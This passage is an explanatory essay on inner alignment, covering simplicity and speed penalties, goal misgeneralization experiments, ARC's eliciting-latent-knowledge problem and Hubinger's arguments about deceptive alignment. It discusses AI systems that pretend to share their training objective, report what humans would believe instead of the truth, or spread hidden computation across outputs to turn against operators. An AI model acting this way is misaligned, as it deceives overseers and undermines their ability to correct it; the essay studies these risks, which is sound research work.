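For L = 400 and ε = δ = 0.01, this comes to about 28,200 examples. With that many, there is at least a 99% chance that every goal that is shorter than the base objective and fits all the data leads to the right action in at least 99% of situations. An 800-bit base objective requires about 55,900 examples. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible shorter goals but adds only about 69 examples to the requirement.

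Training may well select a shorter goal than the base objective, but the bound guarantees that this goal will then perform nearly as well as the base objective would.

The bound also covers only behaviour on the training distribution. The 1% of situations in which the winning goal may go wrong could include every house with a carpet, and a robot sold mostly to people with carpets would then fail almost everywhere. Ruling out goals that fail in one training situation in 1,000 requires setting ε to 0.001, which raises the number of examples needed to about 281,900. No number of examples is enough to rule out goals that fail only in situations that never come up in training. The bound also applies to actions and not goals, so a system that only pretended to share the base objective would pass.

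The 400 bits describe only the goal. If training also has to find the world model and the search machinery, L is the length of the entire system. For a system of a billion bits, the same formula gives about 69 billion examples.

The bound also assumes that the examples are independent random draws, and without that assumption the pessimism of 2019 can be justified. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, studied a learner that sees a sequence one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol from whichever model has the shortest two-part code. (Choosing models this way is called the minimum description length, or MDL, principle.) The symbols may depend on one another in any way. Poland and Hutter proved that if the true source of the data is among the available models, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

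This is about the closest thing to a formal version of the commenter's argument, but convergence can be extremely slow. The bound on the total squared error over all time is 2^K, up to a constant factor, where K is the length of the true model in bits. A Bayesian learner, which averages over all the models instead of picking one, has a total error of at most K ln 2. For a 20-bit model, the first bound is about a million and the second is about 14.

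They give an example in which the learner does that badly. The true sequence is all ones. Each rival model produces ones up to a different point and then zeros forever, and all the models have the same length. At every step, a surviving rival predicts a zero next, while the true model predicts a one. Since neither has a shorter description, the learner gives each symbol a probability of one half until the last rival has been refuted. Each observation refutes only one rival, so with a million models this takes about a million steps.

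Some goals would be hard to rule out for this reason. An example is the family of goals "pursue the base objective until a certain day, then do something else", with one goal for each possible day. Data from before a goal's switch day can't count against that goal, so a longer record only moves the earliest possible switch to a later day.

The error is much less of a problem when the data are drawn independently. In a coin-flip example from Poland and Hutter, the total error still grows exponentially with K, but the error after n flips shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a very long time, which they consider tolerable in practice. They also cite proofs by others that the error always declines quickly for independent data, given a condition on how the models' weights are spread. When they wrote, it was an open question whether anything similar holds more generally, and the example with the ones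 and zeros shows that it can't hold without some further assumption.

The convergence result also requires that the true source be among the models (or, as Poland and Hutter note, something sufficiently close to it). This matters for goals because a network that can't represent the base objective will not come to pursue it exactly, however much data it sees.

### Letting an adversary choose the situations

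Engineers can have a program search for revealing situations instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. In their main example, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". A maze is *distinguishing* if following the proxy can lead to a worse result.

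Abdel Sadek and colleagues first proved that ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy when distinguishing mazes are rare. Ordinary training maximises average reward, but never perfectly. Suppose it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best one, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If distinguishing mazes make up at most a fraction ε of the training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most ε on average, so training may stop at that policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Which of the acceptable policies training finds depends on its inductive bias, which they left out of the model and which would include any simplicity pressure.

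Their alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward that the mouse's policy gets. An adversary picks mazes to maximise regret, and training tries to minimise that maximum. A policy that can see the whole maze could in principle have no regret in any of them. So if training comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, regret is at most ε in every maze that the adversary could have picked, and therefore in any mixture of those mazes that the mouse meets later. The Occam bound, by contrast, allows a goal to fail completely in situations that are rare in training.

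The adversaries in the experiments were two programs that kept a stock of mazes with high estimated regret and trained the mouse on them repeatedly. The more flexible program also made random edits to the mazes in its stock. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both programs with plain random sampling in three small grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

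Under random sampling, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. In another world, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, about 1% of mazes with the cheese elsewhere was enough for the mouse to learn to go for the cheese. With an adversary, 1% was also enough in the corner world, for every adversarial method tested. The flexible adversary did best when it had access to the exact regret of each maze, and it then prevented the mouse from learning the proxy in all three worlds at every tested share above zero.

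Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible reward in each maze. Without this, the adversary used the highest reward the mouse had ever got in that maze. This worked badly in the third world, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the flexible adversary did worse than random sampling there. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The distinguishing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so most of the keys were useless. The mouse rarely got high rewards by chance in those mazes, so the adversary's estimates of the best possible reward were too low.

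The adversaries also couldn't find any distinguishing mazes when the share of them was exactly zero, because the edits in the main experiments couldn't turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, the flexible adversary prevented the agent from learning the proxy even at a share of zero. So the search must be able to reach distinguishing situations, but the original data doesn't have to contain them.

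The whole approach assumes that the reward is correct in unusual situations. That is easy to arrange for cheese. If nobody thought about carpets when writing a cleaning robot's reward, an adversary could fill the training houses with carpets and the robot would still not learn to spare them. (Strictly speaking, the robot would then be pursuing the base objective, and the fault would lie with the base objective.)

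These results don't fit the two-part code well. Random sampling generated new mazes throughout training, so even a small share of distinguishing mazes should have been enough to favour the base objective with long enough training. But in the dish world, much longer training made the mouse only slightly more robust. That looks more like the ε in the theorem, a fixed tolerance below which a proxy's mistakes hardly count, or a penalty λ that doesn't fade as the data grow. If this is how training generally works, raising d matters even more than the crossover formula implies.

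### A test with coloured digits

The best quantitative evidence for the crossover comes from image classifiers. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) used the two-part code to predict which image features a neural network would rely on after training on a given amount of data. Their study is about features rather than goals, but the same trade-off, L + N · d, would apply to goals if training behaves like a two-part code.

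Their images show handwritten digits, adapted from a benchmark called Colored MNIST, and the network has to decide whether the digit is below five. Each image belongs to one of two environments and can contain three kinds of clue:

- The shape of the digit, which determines the label apart from any noise that the researchers add. This is the robust clue, since it works in both environments.
- The colour of the digit. In one environment digits labelled low are green and digits labelled high are red, and in the other it's the reverse.
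- A watermark, which is a pattern of 32 binary pixels down the right-hand edge. Each environment has its own bank of K random patterns, so a network that has memorised all 2K of them can tell which environment an image comes from. With this and the colour, it can work out the label.

They used these to set up two scenarios. In Scenario A, three quarters of the images come from one environment, the watermark is absent and the labels contain no noise. Colour gives the right answer 75% of the time, while shape is harder to learn but can always give the right answer. Encoding the labels takes about 0.81 more bits per image when relying on colour than when reading the shapes perfectly. The theory predicts that a network will rely on colour when data are scarce and switch to shape once N is large enough for the bits saved on labels to exceed the extra bits needed to describe the shape rule.

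In Scenario B, the environments are equally common, which makes colour useless on its own. The researchers also flip 15% of the labels at random, so shape can be right at most 85% of the time. But colour follows the flipped label, so a network that has memorised the watermarks (100 patterns, with K = 50) can get every image right. Shape is now the simpler clue, but using it takes about 0.61 more bits per image than using the watermark. The theory predicts that the network will use shape for a while and then switch to the watermark.

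The network therefore relies on the robust clue only above a threshold, N_min, below which it relies on a simple shortcut. Some tasks also have an upper threshold, N_max, above which it relies on a complicated clue tied to particular environments. More varied environments should reduce N_min. If the two environments in Scenario A were closer in size, for instance, colour would predict the label less well, and the network would switch to shape at a lower N.

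Marty and colleagues needed description lengths to locate the thresholds. They could not calculate these exactly, so they estimated them by *prequential coding*. They scrambled every clue but one, trained a new network on a small number of images, and measured how badly it predicted the next batch. Then they added that batch to the training set and trained another network from scratch, repeating this with ever larger batches. They took the description length to be the total loss on these predictions minus the loss a fully trained network would have had on the same images. On this measure, a clue is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. They also allowed for networks that have learned a clue only partly, such as one that picks up the rough outlines of digits but misses the finer details of handwriting.

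They then trained ordinary networks on all the clues together, with different amounts of data, and shuffled one clue at a time across the test images. The more accuracy dropped, the more the network must have relied on that clue. The networks switched clues at about the predicted amounts of data, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed switching points across all the configurations they tried. In Scenario A, networks switched to shape with less data when colour was less reliable. In Scenario B, they switched to the watermark with less data when labels were noisier, and needed more data when the banks of patterns were larger.

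That fit is impressive, but it is only indirect evidence about program length. The description lengths come from how quickly networks learn each clue on its own, so the experiment mainly shows that these learning speeds predict which clue networks rely on when the clues compete. This may be enough for the limiting argument, which needs only some measure of simplicity that training does follow. But it means that a "simple" goal would be one that networks learn quickly, which need not be the one with the shortest definition in English.

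The study has other limits, most of which Marty and colleagues state themselves. Their theory assumes that each candidate solution uses a separate clue, so it predicts sudden switches between clues, but the real networks switched gradually and used a mixture in between. Real tasks usually have many partly reliable clues that interact, and may have no dominant one. The networks had only two hidden layers and the images were 32 by 32 pixels, largely to save compute, because every point on a prequential curve requires training a network from scratch.

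More data did not always help in Scenario B. The network's reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data, then fell as the network came to rely on the watermark. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can sometimes protect a robust solution, because the more complicated alternative then offers too little benefit to justify its added complexity.

In the crossover calculation, the base objective needed no corrections, so no rival could do better and more data could only help it. In Scenario B, the shape of the digit loses because it is not the best predictor of the labels used in training. The nearest equivalent for a goal would be a base objective with errors in it. Suppose a sensor scores the cleaning robot's floors and misreads 15% of them, always in houses with patterned tiles. With little data, "clean floors" might be the simplest goal that does well. With enough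 data, training would favour a goal that also fits the sensor's errors. The learned objective would then have moved closer to the base objective as the sensor computes it, and further from what the engineers wanted.

Marty and colleagues also infer that *pretraining*, in which a network learns from broad, general data before it learns from the task itself, should let it learn a complex solution from less task data. The network already has some of the structure that the solution needs, so the solution should take fewer additional bits. They didn't test this inference. If they are right, pretraining should help more with learning digit shapes than watermarks, since general data can teach a network a lot about shapes but nothing about which random patterns belong to which environment. Pretraining would then lower N_min while leaving N_max about the same or even raising it, so the network would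 learn the robust clue over a wider range of dataset sizes.

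## What changes when running time is penalised instead of length

Like checkmate, "leave as many descendants as possible" is a goal that is short to state but takes a lot of computation to pursue, because anyone following it would have to work out how each action would affect their number of descendants. Only a penalty on running time increases with this computation, so it can favour different goals from a penalty on length.

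### Proxies as work done in advance

Hubinger and colleagues describe the choice of proxies as a form of *pre-computation*. Training determines once which quantities serve the base objective and produces a system that pursues them. The system then doesn't need to infer, each time it acts, how what it perceives relates to the base objective. That inference could take a lot of computation, and mistakes in it could leave the system with a worse score than ready-made proxies would have given it.

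Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example. Humans care about food, resources, community and mating, which are fairly easy to pursue and which went together with survival and reproduction in the ancestral environment. A human who was robustly aligned with evolution would care about spreading their genes, and would have to infer that eating, cooperating and avoiding pain all help with that in the long run. Real children avoid stubbing their toes because they dislike pain, but a child aligned with evolution would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

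Pre-computation only helps if the connection between the proxy and the base objective is fairly stable, but it need not be perfect. Suppose a cleaning robot has a million computing steps for each decision. It can compare 100 plans if it takes 10,000 steps to trace each plan's effects on the cleanliness of the floor, or 10,000 plans if it takes 100 steps to estimate how much dust each will collect. Even if dust collected is a slightly wrong measure, the best of 10,000 plans by that measure may well leave the floor cleaner than the best of 100 plans by the right one.

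More varied training data favours the base objective under a length penalty, because it makes a patchwork of proxies longer, but it may favour proxies under a time penalty. Hubinger and colleagues expect complex environments to push training towards proxies, because such environments offer more inference to save and more quantities that could serve as proxies. For example, a robot with a separate proxy for each of 1,024 kinds of room could find the right one with ten yes-or-no tests. The list of proxies would be very long, but a penalty on steps would count only the tests.

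A time penalty also makes learned optimizers less likely to arise, since search takes time. Hubinger and colleagues call the penalty a double-edged sword because the optimizers that still arise are more likely to pursue proxies. Training might even select a pseudo-aligned optimizer that would have lost to a robustly aligned one without the time penalty.

Whether a time penalty helps overall depends on the sizes of the two effects. Suppose that without the penalty, half of all training runs produce an optimizer and 40% of those optimizers pursue a proxy, so 20% of all runs end with an optimizer that pursues a proxy. If the penalty cuts the share of runs that produce an optimizer to 10% and raises the share of optimizers that pursue a proxy to 90%, the total falls to 9%. If 30% of runs still produce an optimizer and 90% of those pursue a proxy, the total rises to 27%. Hubinger and colleagues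 argue for the direction of each effect but don't estimate its size.

A severe enough penalty on steps may produce a lookup table, which has no learned objective, instead of an optimizer. Take the earlier task with thirty yes-or-no inputs, and suppose that training has covered a million of the 2^30 possible cases. A table can answer any case in thirty steps, and it gets a perfect training score if the rows for those million cases are right. The other 99.9% of the rows can hold anything. A penalty on steps doesn't favour any particular way of filling them, so the table's answers on new inputs are arbitrary and it isn't much use. A penalty on length would favour filling them by the same rule as the first million, because one rule is shorter than a billion separate entries.

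### Two ways to charge for time

Real systems face some mixture of the two pressures, so one needs a rate of exchange between bits and steps. Leonid Levin proposed the best-known one, which *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) traces to a 1984 paper. Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program and takes the minimum over all programs that output the string x:

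```
Kt(x)  =  min { |p| + ⌈log t⌉ : p outputs x in at most t steps }
```

The logarithm is to base 2 and the brackets round it up to a whole number. Doubling the running time therefore costs one bit.

Levin's measure is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out. The program that simply prints x has a known score under the measure, and that score limits both the length and the running time of any program that scores lower. Only finitely many programs fall within those limits, so one can run each of them for the permitted number of steps and check whether it prints x.

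One can also turn the measure into a *speed prior*, a version of the universal prior that takes time into account. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) defines one that gives a program p with running time t the weight

```
2^−(|p| + log t)  =  2^−|p| / t
```

so a program that takes twice as long gets half the weight.

The alternative is a linear penalty, which charges a fixed price for every step:

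```
cost(p)  =  |p| + c · t
```

The two rules can give opposite answers about which system is simpler. Suppose one system, the goal-reasoner, pursues the base objective and works out what serves it before each decision. It takes 400 bits to describe and uses 2^30 steps per decision, a little over a billion. Another, the proxy-follower, has a list of proxies that takes 600 bits to describe, and it uses only 2^10 steps per decision. Let the linear penalty be one millionth of a bit per step.

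| | Goal-reasoner | Proxy-follower |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 400 bits | 600 bits |
| Steps per decision | 2^30 | 2^10 |
| Levin's measure | 430 bits | 610 bits |
| Length plus linear penalty | about 1,474 bits | about 600 bits |

Levin's measure favours the goal-reasoner by 180 bits, because a millionfold difference in speed counts for only 20 bits. The linear penalty favours the proxy-follower by about 874 bits. For these two systems, any linear penalty above about 0.19 millionths of a bit per step favours the proxy-follower. A logarithmic penalty would do so only if log t were multiplied by more than ten.

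A penalty on running time doesn't by itself favour proxies. If the penalty is logarithmic, it's close to a penalty on length unless running times differ by astronomical factors, and most of the arguments about length still apply. The double-edged sword requires a stronger penalty.

The choice of computer also matters more under the linear rule. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) states that suitably efficient universal machines can imitate another machine with a constant number of extra bits and a slowdown by a factor of roughly log t. For the goal-reasoner, log t is 30. Ignoring constants, this slowdown adds about 5 bits under Levin's measure, but it raises the linear penalty for running time from about 1,074 bits to about 32,000.

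*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* discusses whether such a penalty could rule out dangerous computations altogether. An engineer would replace log t with a function f(t) of their choice. A system that can either store some information or compute it will compute it only if f(t) is less than the number of bits this saves, so f limits how long a worthwhile computation can be. In the example above, the goal-reasoner would have a lower total penalty than the proxy-follower at up to 2^210 steps under Levin's rule, but only up to about 54,000 steps if f(t) is the square root of t. An engineer who thought that only long computations were dangerous could in principle set the limit just below them.

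The outline gives two reasons for doubting that this would work. First, a human brain has about the same processing power at all times, so the total computation behind a series of actions grows only in proportion to the length of the series. Any system needs at least that much time to produce a long series of outputs, so a ceiling that allows long series can't exclude something with human-like intelligence. Second, a ceiling doesn't stop a harmful computation that can be spread over many outputs. If a system must do a billion steps of work before it can turn against its operators, and it has a million outputs to produce, it can do a thousand extra steps with each output. A commenter added that any ceiling that did exclude learned optimizers might be so low that the remaining systems couldn't compete with ordinary ones.

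According to the same outline, some researchers think time limits make the problem worse, because a system with little time has an extra reason to use complex, value-driven computation to decide how to spend it. The outline reaches no conclusion on whether penalising time helps or hurts overall.

### Can the smallest circuit be misaligned?

The conjecture about Boolean circuits in the 2019 paper goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Open question*, a short 2018 post, he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be what he called a daemon, a system that predicts well because it has noticed that only good predictors survive, and that would use its predictions for its own ends if conditions changed. He was fairly convinced that Solomonoff induction had this problem, which he blamed on "too much compute". He suspected that selecting purely for computational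 efficiency would remove it.

He argued that a system of this kind does unnecessary work. If it uses complicated reasoning to decide whether to predict well, and the answer in training is always yes, then one could replace the reasoning with a fixed "yes". The resulting circuit would be smaller and could never decide to stop predicting well.

This is hard to turn into a proof. Christiano thought the most serious difficulty was that nobody had a good definition of a daemon. Another was that a circuit's unnecessary reasoning may be so entangled with its useful work, in an extreme case by cryptographic scrambling, that no efficient procedure can separate them. A smaller circuit might still exist, but one couldn't prove it by giving an efficient way to build it from the original.

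Using evolution as an example, a commenter considered the smallest circuit that does as well as humans at maximising reproductive fitness in some range of environments. The commenter suggested that it would be better for the circuit to aim directly at useful subgoals, such as tasty food and allies, than to reason back from fitness every time. It would then keep pursuing those subgoals in environments where they no longer served fitness. Christiano agreed that the point was important, and said his argument plausibly applied to only one of two kinds of daemon. Removing unnecessary reasoning eliminates a system that does the task as a means to something else. But a system that pursues pre-computed proxies already lacks that reasoning, and it is small partly because it is misaligned.

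Another commenter proposed a counterexample in which the danger comes from the task. A circuit learns to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games, so the smallest circuit that does this well has to model the opponent. The opponent knows that the later games will be different, so in the training games it imitates another player, chosen so that the best response to that player will be easy to beat later. The circuit learns to predict the imitated player and wins in training, but loses the later games.

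#### A circuit that trains its own models

Hubinger proposed a more general argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He uses "deceptive" for any system that behaves well in training and then fails in a harmful way elsewhere, whether or not it meant to. The argument relies on *meta-learning*, in which a system learns how to learn: given examples of a new task, it finds a policy for that task and then runs it. It makes two assumptions:

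1. There is a set of natural tasks for which the smallest circuit works by searching for a good policy and then running the policy it finds.
2. For at least one task in the set, the policy that this circuit finds is deceptive.

An example might be a large set of tasks of the form "classify this image, given these labelled images". Let M be the smallest circuit that reaches some average score across the whole set. The tasks can be combined into one that starts by picking an original task at random and keeps the system in it until the end. The average score on this combined task equals the average across the set, so M is also the smallest circuit that reaches the required score on it. Sometimes the task picked is the one from the second assumption, and M then finds and runs a deceptive policy.

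The argument works because the time penalty applies to the circuit M as a whole, and the quickest search M can run may not find the fastest model. If that search finds short models instead, M will contain whatever problems short models have, even though M itself is fast. Hubinger left open whether some other penalty could make the circuit search only for minimal circuits, which might break the counterexample.

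The construction itself may not add much. One commenter noticed that the proof doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means, so any other property could replace it. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that M searches. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, there is also a single task whose smallest circuit misbehaves. The converse is trivial, since a set can contain just one task. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, but said he included the detail about search to make the assumptions plausible.

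The conclusion depends on those assumptions, and a second commenter didn't accept the first one. They argued that we use machine learning for image recognition because we can't write a program that does it directly. If we could, the direct program would be faster, so the fastest program should contain the result of the search and skip the search. If there are several tasks, it could first check which one it has been given, then run the right policy.

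Hubinger replied that this stops working when there are too many tasks. He would be surprised if anything could find the minimum of any convex function (roughly, one shaped like a bowl) faster than a search procedure like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The commenter conceded that a table wouldn't work for infinitely many functions but still expected the fastest solution to be a collection of very good heuristics. The commenter saw learning as what you do when you don't know enough about a problem to write the heuristics down.

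A lookup table is also unlikely to be the smallest circuit. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* points out that tables grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and that textbook AI algorithms mostly exist to get useful answers to exponentially large problems in far less than exponential time. A full table for multiplying two 32-bit numbers needs 2^64 rows, while a circuit using the schoolbook method needs a few thousand gates. We should therefore expect the smallest circuit for a hard problem to contain a sophisticated algorithm, if one exists. This gives some support to Hubinger's first assumption, though the algorithm need not be one that trains new models.

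Hubinger concluded only that a time penalty can't be the whole answer to misaligned objectives, though it might still be part of one. A later commenter on Christiano's post found the argument reasonably convincing, but asked whether the search for small circuits caused the problem or merely failed to prevent one that came from elsewhere. If the search isn't the cause, getting the learned system to penalise computation in its own searches too might still avoid the problem.

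### When the intended answer is the faster one

The pre-computation argument assumes that pursuing what the engineers want takes more computation than pursuing a proxy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered a problem where the reverse may be true. Its 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, is about getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the people questioning it can't check its answers.

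Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Engineers add a second part, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". They train it on cases in which a person can tell what happened. Two kinds of reporter get a perfect score:

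- A *direct translator* finds the place in the predictor's world model that represents the diamond, and reports what it finds there.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that as the answer.

If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it's still there. What a person would believe is a proxy for the truth, and the training data fits both equally well. ARC therefore looked for a penalty that would favour the translator.

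ARC wanted a method that would work however the predictor turned out, so it rejected a proposal once it could describe one plausible case where the proposal would fail. Its counterexamples therefore show that a penalty can fail, but not that it usually does.

#### A penalty on length

A penalty on length should favour a translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a model of everything a person knows about the world, including how concepts relate to each other, while the translator only has to specify where each concept is in the predictor. Training a reporter to answer a single question could widen the difference in length, because the translator would then need only a few concepts and the simulator would still need the whole human model.

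ARC's counterexample is a very large predictor. The length of the human simulator depends on the human's model of the world, so it stays the same as the predictor grows. The translator may get longer, with no obvious limit. Suppose the predictor represents the world in terms of fundamental physics and the question is how many people are in the room. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid bodies and people, and each layer may add to its length. As an invented example, if the human model takes 100 million bits and the translator takes 1% as many bits as the predictor, the human simulator becomes shorter than the translator once the predictor exceeds 10 billion bits.

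ARC admits that the physics example isn't very realistic and couldn't go on forever, because the physical world is only finitely complex. But it thinks that other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect, and that translation might already be quite complex for existing networks. A commenter also objected that in ARC's harder cases, the person has learned as much as possible with help from other AI systems. Giving the predictor more computation would also mean giving those systems more, so the human simulator might have to grow as well.

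#### A penalty on time

Simulating a person also takes a lot of computation, even for one simple question. The translator needs less, because the predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond in order to predict the video, and the translator can look up the result. In the evolutionary example, the proxy, dislike of pain, saved the child a long inference. Here the predictor has already made the long inference, so using the proxy adds computation instead of saving it.

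A large predictor could defeat this penalty too if simulating a person took a fixed amount of time. If the predictor's world model has 10^13 parts, a translator may have to consult a great many of them, which could be slow even if each one takes very little time. But the human simulator that worries ARC draws the best conclusions it can from the evidence, and this is extremely hard for some evidence, such as an encrypted message. If training included enough problems that were hard to solve from the evidence but that the predictor had already solved, the translator might keep its speed advantage however large the predictor became.

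The counterexample is a training set in which the inferences a person would need to make are never very hard. The simulator's running time then has a fixed ceiling, and with a large enough predictor, the translator takes longer to run than the simulator. It's unclear whether adding harder problems would avoid this. The predictor might not be able to break encryption either, for instance, and then the translator would have no advantage. ARC still thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, and couldn't rule out that a clever dataset would make translation faster than simulation. It left this for further research.

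ARC also tried penalising the reporter for all the computation that went into whatever it read from the predictor. The predictor computes that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes whether someone will later notice a clue on the video, such as a rip in a fake screen. An honest reporter can answer from the first result, but a human simulator needs the later one, which takes more computation.

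This fails when the predictor can determine what people will believe before it can determine what is true. Suppose a very competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will then take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, even though the robber might not take it. A reporter that stops at the first good argument for either "the diamond is safe" or "people will think it's safe" can then answer before the honest reporter does. If stopping early ever saves time in training, a time penalty could favour this reporter.

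Checking the reporter's answers against each other can make cheating take longer to compute. If a reporter describes tampering in one case but not in another that differs only in how obvious the tampering was, it's probably reporting what people would notice. To pass such checks, a dishonest reporter would have to consider many other cases before answering, so honesty might become the quickest way to get a good score. ARC suspected that some consistent way of cheating would always exist, and thought a reporter could probably find it quickly in some possible cases, but said its argument was far from conclusive.

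It concluded overall that speed penalties seemed to give direct translation a real advantage but didn't solve the problem on their own. Christiano's worry about scrambled circuits came up again in ARC's *ELK prize results*, a later review of other people's proposals. Some of those proposals fail because a human simulator can be so obfuscated that it doesn't help with other tasks that involve predicting people. Poor results on those tasks therefore don't show that a reporter is a translator.

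The effect of a time penalty therefore depends on what the system has to compute anyway. The penalty pushes towards a proxy if working out the link to the intended goal would take extra computation, as with the stubbed toe. It can push towards the intended goal if the system already needs that information for something else and the proxy requires a separate calculation.

### Time pressure on present models

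Most current language models are *transformers*, which pass every token (a word or part of a word) through the same fixed stack of layers, however hard the question is. This makes any calculation that needs more layers impossible within a single token, but it doesn't penalise longer calculations that fit.

A cap can still favour proxies, because layers that work out how an action relates to a distant goal can't also be used to choose a good action. The robot had the same problem when it had a million steps to divide between understanding its goal and comparing plans. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues noted that, for many models, engineers used vastly more computation for training than for running them. They thought it was generally better in such cases for training to do the optimizing and produce a network of finely tuned heuristics.

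Written reasoning raises the cap on running time. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can read them back and build on them, spending thousands of passes through its layers on one answer. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated the general effect in their discussion of *statefulness*. They argued that a system that can save and recall information has more time to complete its computations, which reduces the implicit penalty on time and favours learned optimizers. Their example was a recurrent network, which passes information from one time step to the next. By the pre-computation argument, the extra time should also reduce the time penalty for reasoning from a distant goal, and so weaken the pressure towards proxies among the optimizers that do arise.

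Developers can bring the pressure back by penalising long answers in *reinforcement learning*, where a model tries things out and is rewarded for good results. A fixed penalty per token grows linearly with the number of tokens. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.00001 points. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens loses 0.2 points, while one that uses a learned shortcut and writes 2,000 tokens loses 0.02. The shortcut earns more on average as long as it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than 18 percentage points. If the penalty were instead proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens, going from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens would add the same penalty as going from 20 to 200.

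A penalty on tokens counts only the reasoning a model writes out. A model might respond by moving some of that reasoning into its layers, which would shorten its answers without changing what it pursues. Or it might stop tracing the consequences of its actions and rely on a proxy. Either response would reduce the number of tokens, so shorter answers are not evidence of a change in goals. Measuring such a change would require training otherwise identical models with and without the penalty, then testing them in situations where the proxy and the base objective call for different actions.

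Length pressure remains when running time is penalised. Christiano thought his question about minimal circuits had little importance in itself, because nearly all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity. A transformer, for instance, applies the same parameters to every token. A model trained with a token penalty is therefore under both kinds of pressure. Judging by the numbers for the goal-reasoner and the proxy-follower, the outcome could depend on the relative weight of the two pressures, which for a real network would have to be found by experiment.

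## How the cost of a goal depends on what the system already knows

So far, the cleaning robot's base objective has taken 400 bits, which is roughly what it might take to describe clean floors to a system that knows nothing about floors, dirt or owners. A capable robot already knows about all three because it needs that knowledge to plan its cleaning. A length penalty then counts only the extra bits needed to turn some of this knowledge into a goal. Time penalties worked similarly in ARC's vault example, where the honest reporter was fast because the predictor had already done most of the computation.

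In the chain rule, those extra bits are K(g | W), the *conditional description length* of a goal g given a world model W. Suppose W already represents the goal as one of N concepts. Then g can be described by a *pointer* to that concept, which takes about log₂ N bits plus a constant. With a million concepts, a pointer takes about 20 bits, whether it refers to dust or to everything the owners mean by a clean floor.

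This changes most of the earlier calculations. A 40-bit proxy used to be 360 bits shorter than the base objective, and now the two are about the same length. Even a patchwork of only two proxies is now longer than the base objective, since two 20-bit proxies and a 10-bit weight total 50 bits. Leaving out the clause about carpets no longer shortens the goal, because the robot's concept of what its owners want already includes that clause. A goal without it would need the pointer plus an instruction to ignore carpets.

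The amount of data needed also falls. If a proxy's pointer is 5 bits shorter than the base objective's and the proxy costs 0.01 extra bits per example, the base objective gives the shorter total after 500 examples, where a gap of 300 bits took 30,000. With L = 20, the Occam bound asks for about 1,850 examples instead of 28,200. (This holds only if the world model is fixed before those examples arrive. Otherwise the language in which one measures the goals could depend on the data that are supposed to test them.)

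Pretraining may well provide such a world model, which is one way to understand Marty and colleagues' prediction that it should reduce the task data a network needs. But pretraining also shortens the descriptions of rival goals. A model trained on enough human text to learn the concept of honesty also learns the concepts of flattery, reward and paperclips, and each of these four takes about 20 bits to pick out. Conditional description length therefore removes most of the advantage that crude proxies had, without giving the intended goal an advantage.

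The system may also have no concept that exactly matches the intended goal. If the robot has learned "clean" from the way most people use the word, and its owners are unusually fussy, a pointer to that concept needs corrections, which take extra bits to specify. A rival goal that matches an existing concept doesn't need those extra bits.

### Three ways to do well in training

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, compares three kinds of system that would all get a perfect score, even after as much adversarial training as anyone likes. He assumes that all of them fully understand what the engineers want. To tell them apart he uses an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible:

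- An *internally aligned* system has the intended goal built in. Jesus follows the Bible because he has the same values as God.
- A *corrigibly aligned* system has a pointer to the intended goal. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it closely.
- A *deceptively aligned* system has some other goal and complies for strategic reasons. Blaise Pascal might prefer to spend his time on mathematics, but he follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

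The Pascals are the schemers of the counting argument.

In Hubinger's analogy, Luther would not rewrite himself to care about his current reading of the Bible, because he might find out that he had misread it. Having a pointer to the source lets him correct mistakes about what it says, but doesn't protect him from following the wrong source. If someone had given Luther a forged Bible and his pointer referred to that book, he would study it just as carefully.

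Hubinger also uses the example of a duckling. It has no built-in description of its mother, only a short rule that makes it care about the first thing it sees after hatching. That is usually its mother, but if it sees a person first, it follows the person. Even a duckling that learned which animal had laid its egg would still follow the person, because the rule depends only on what it saw first.

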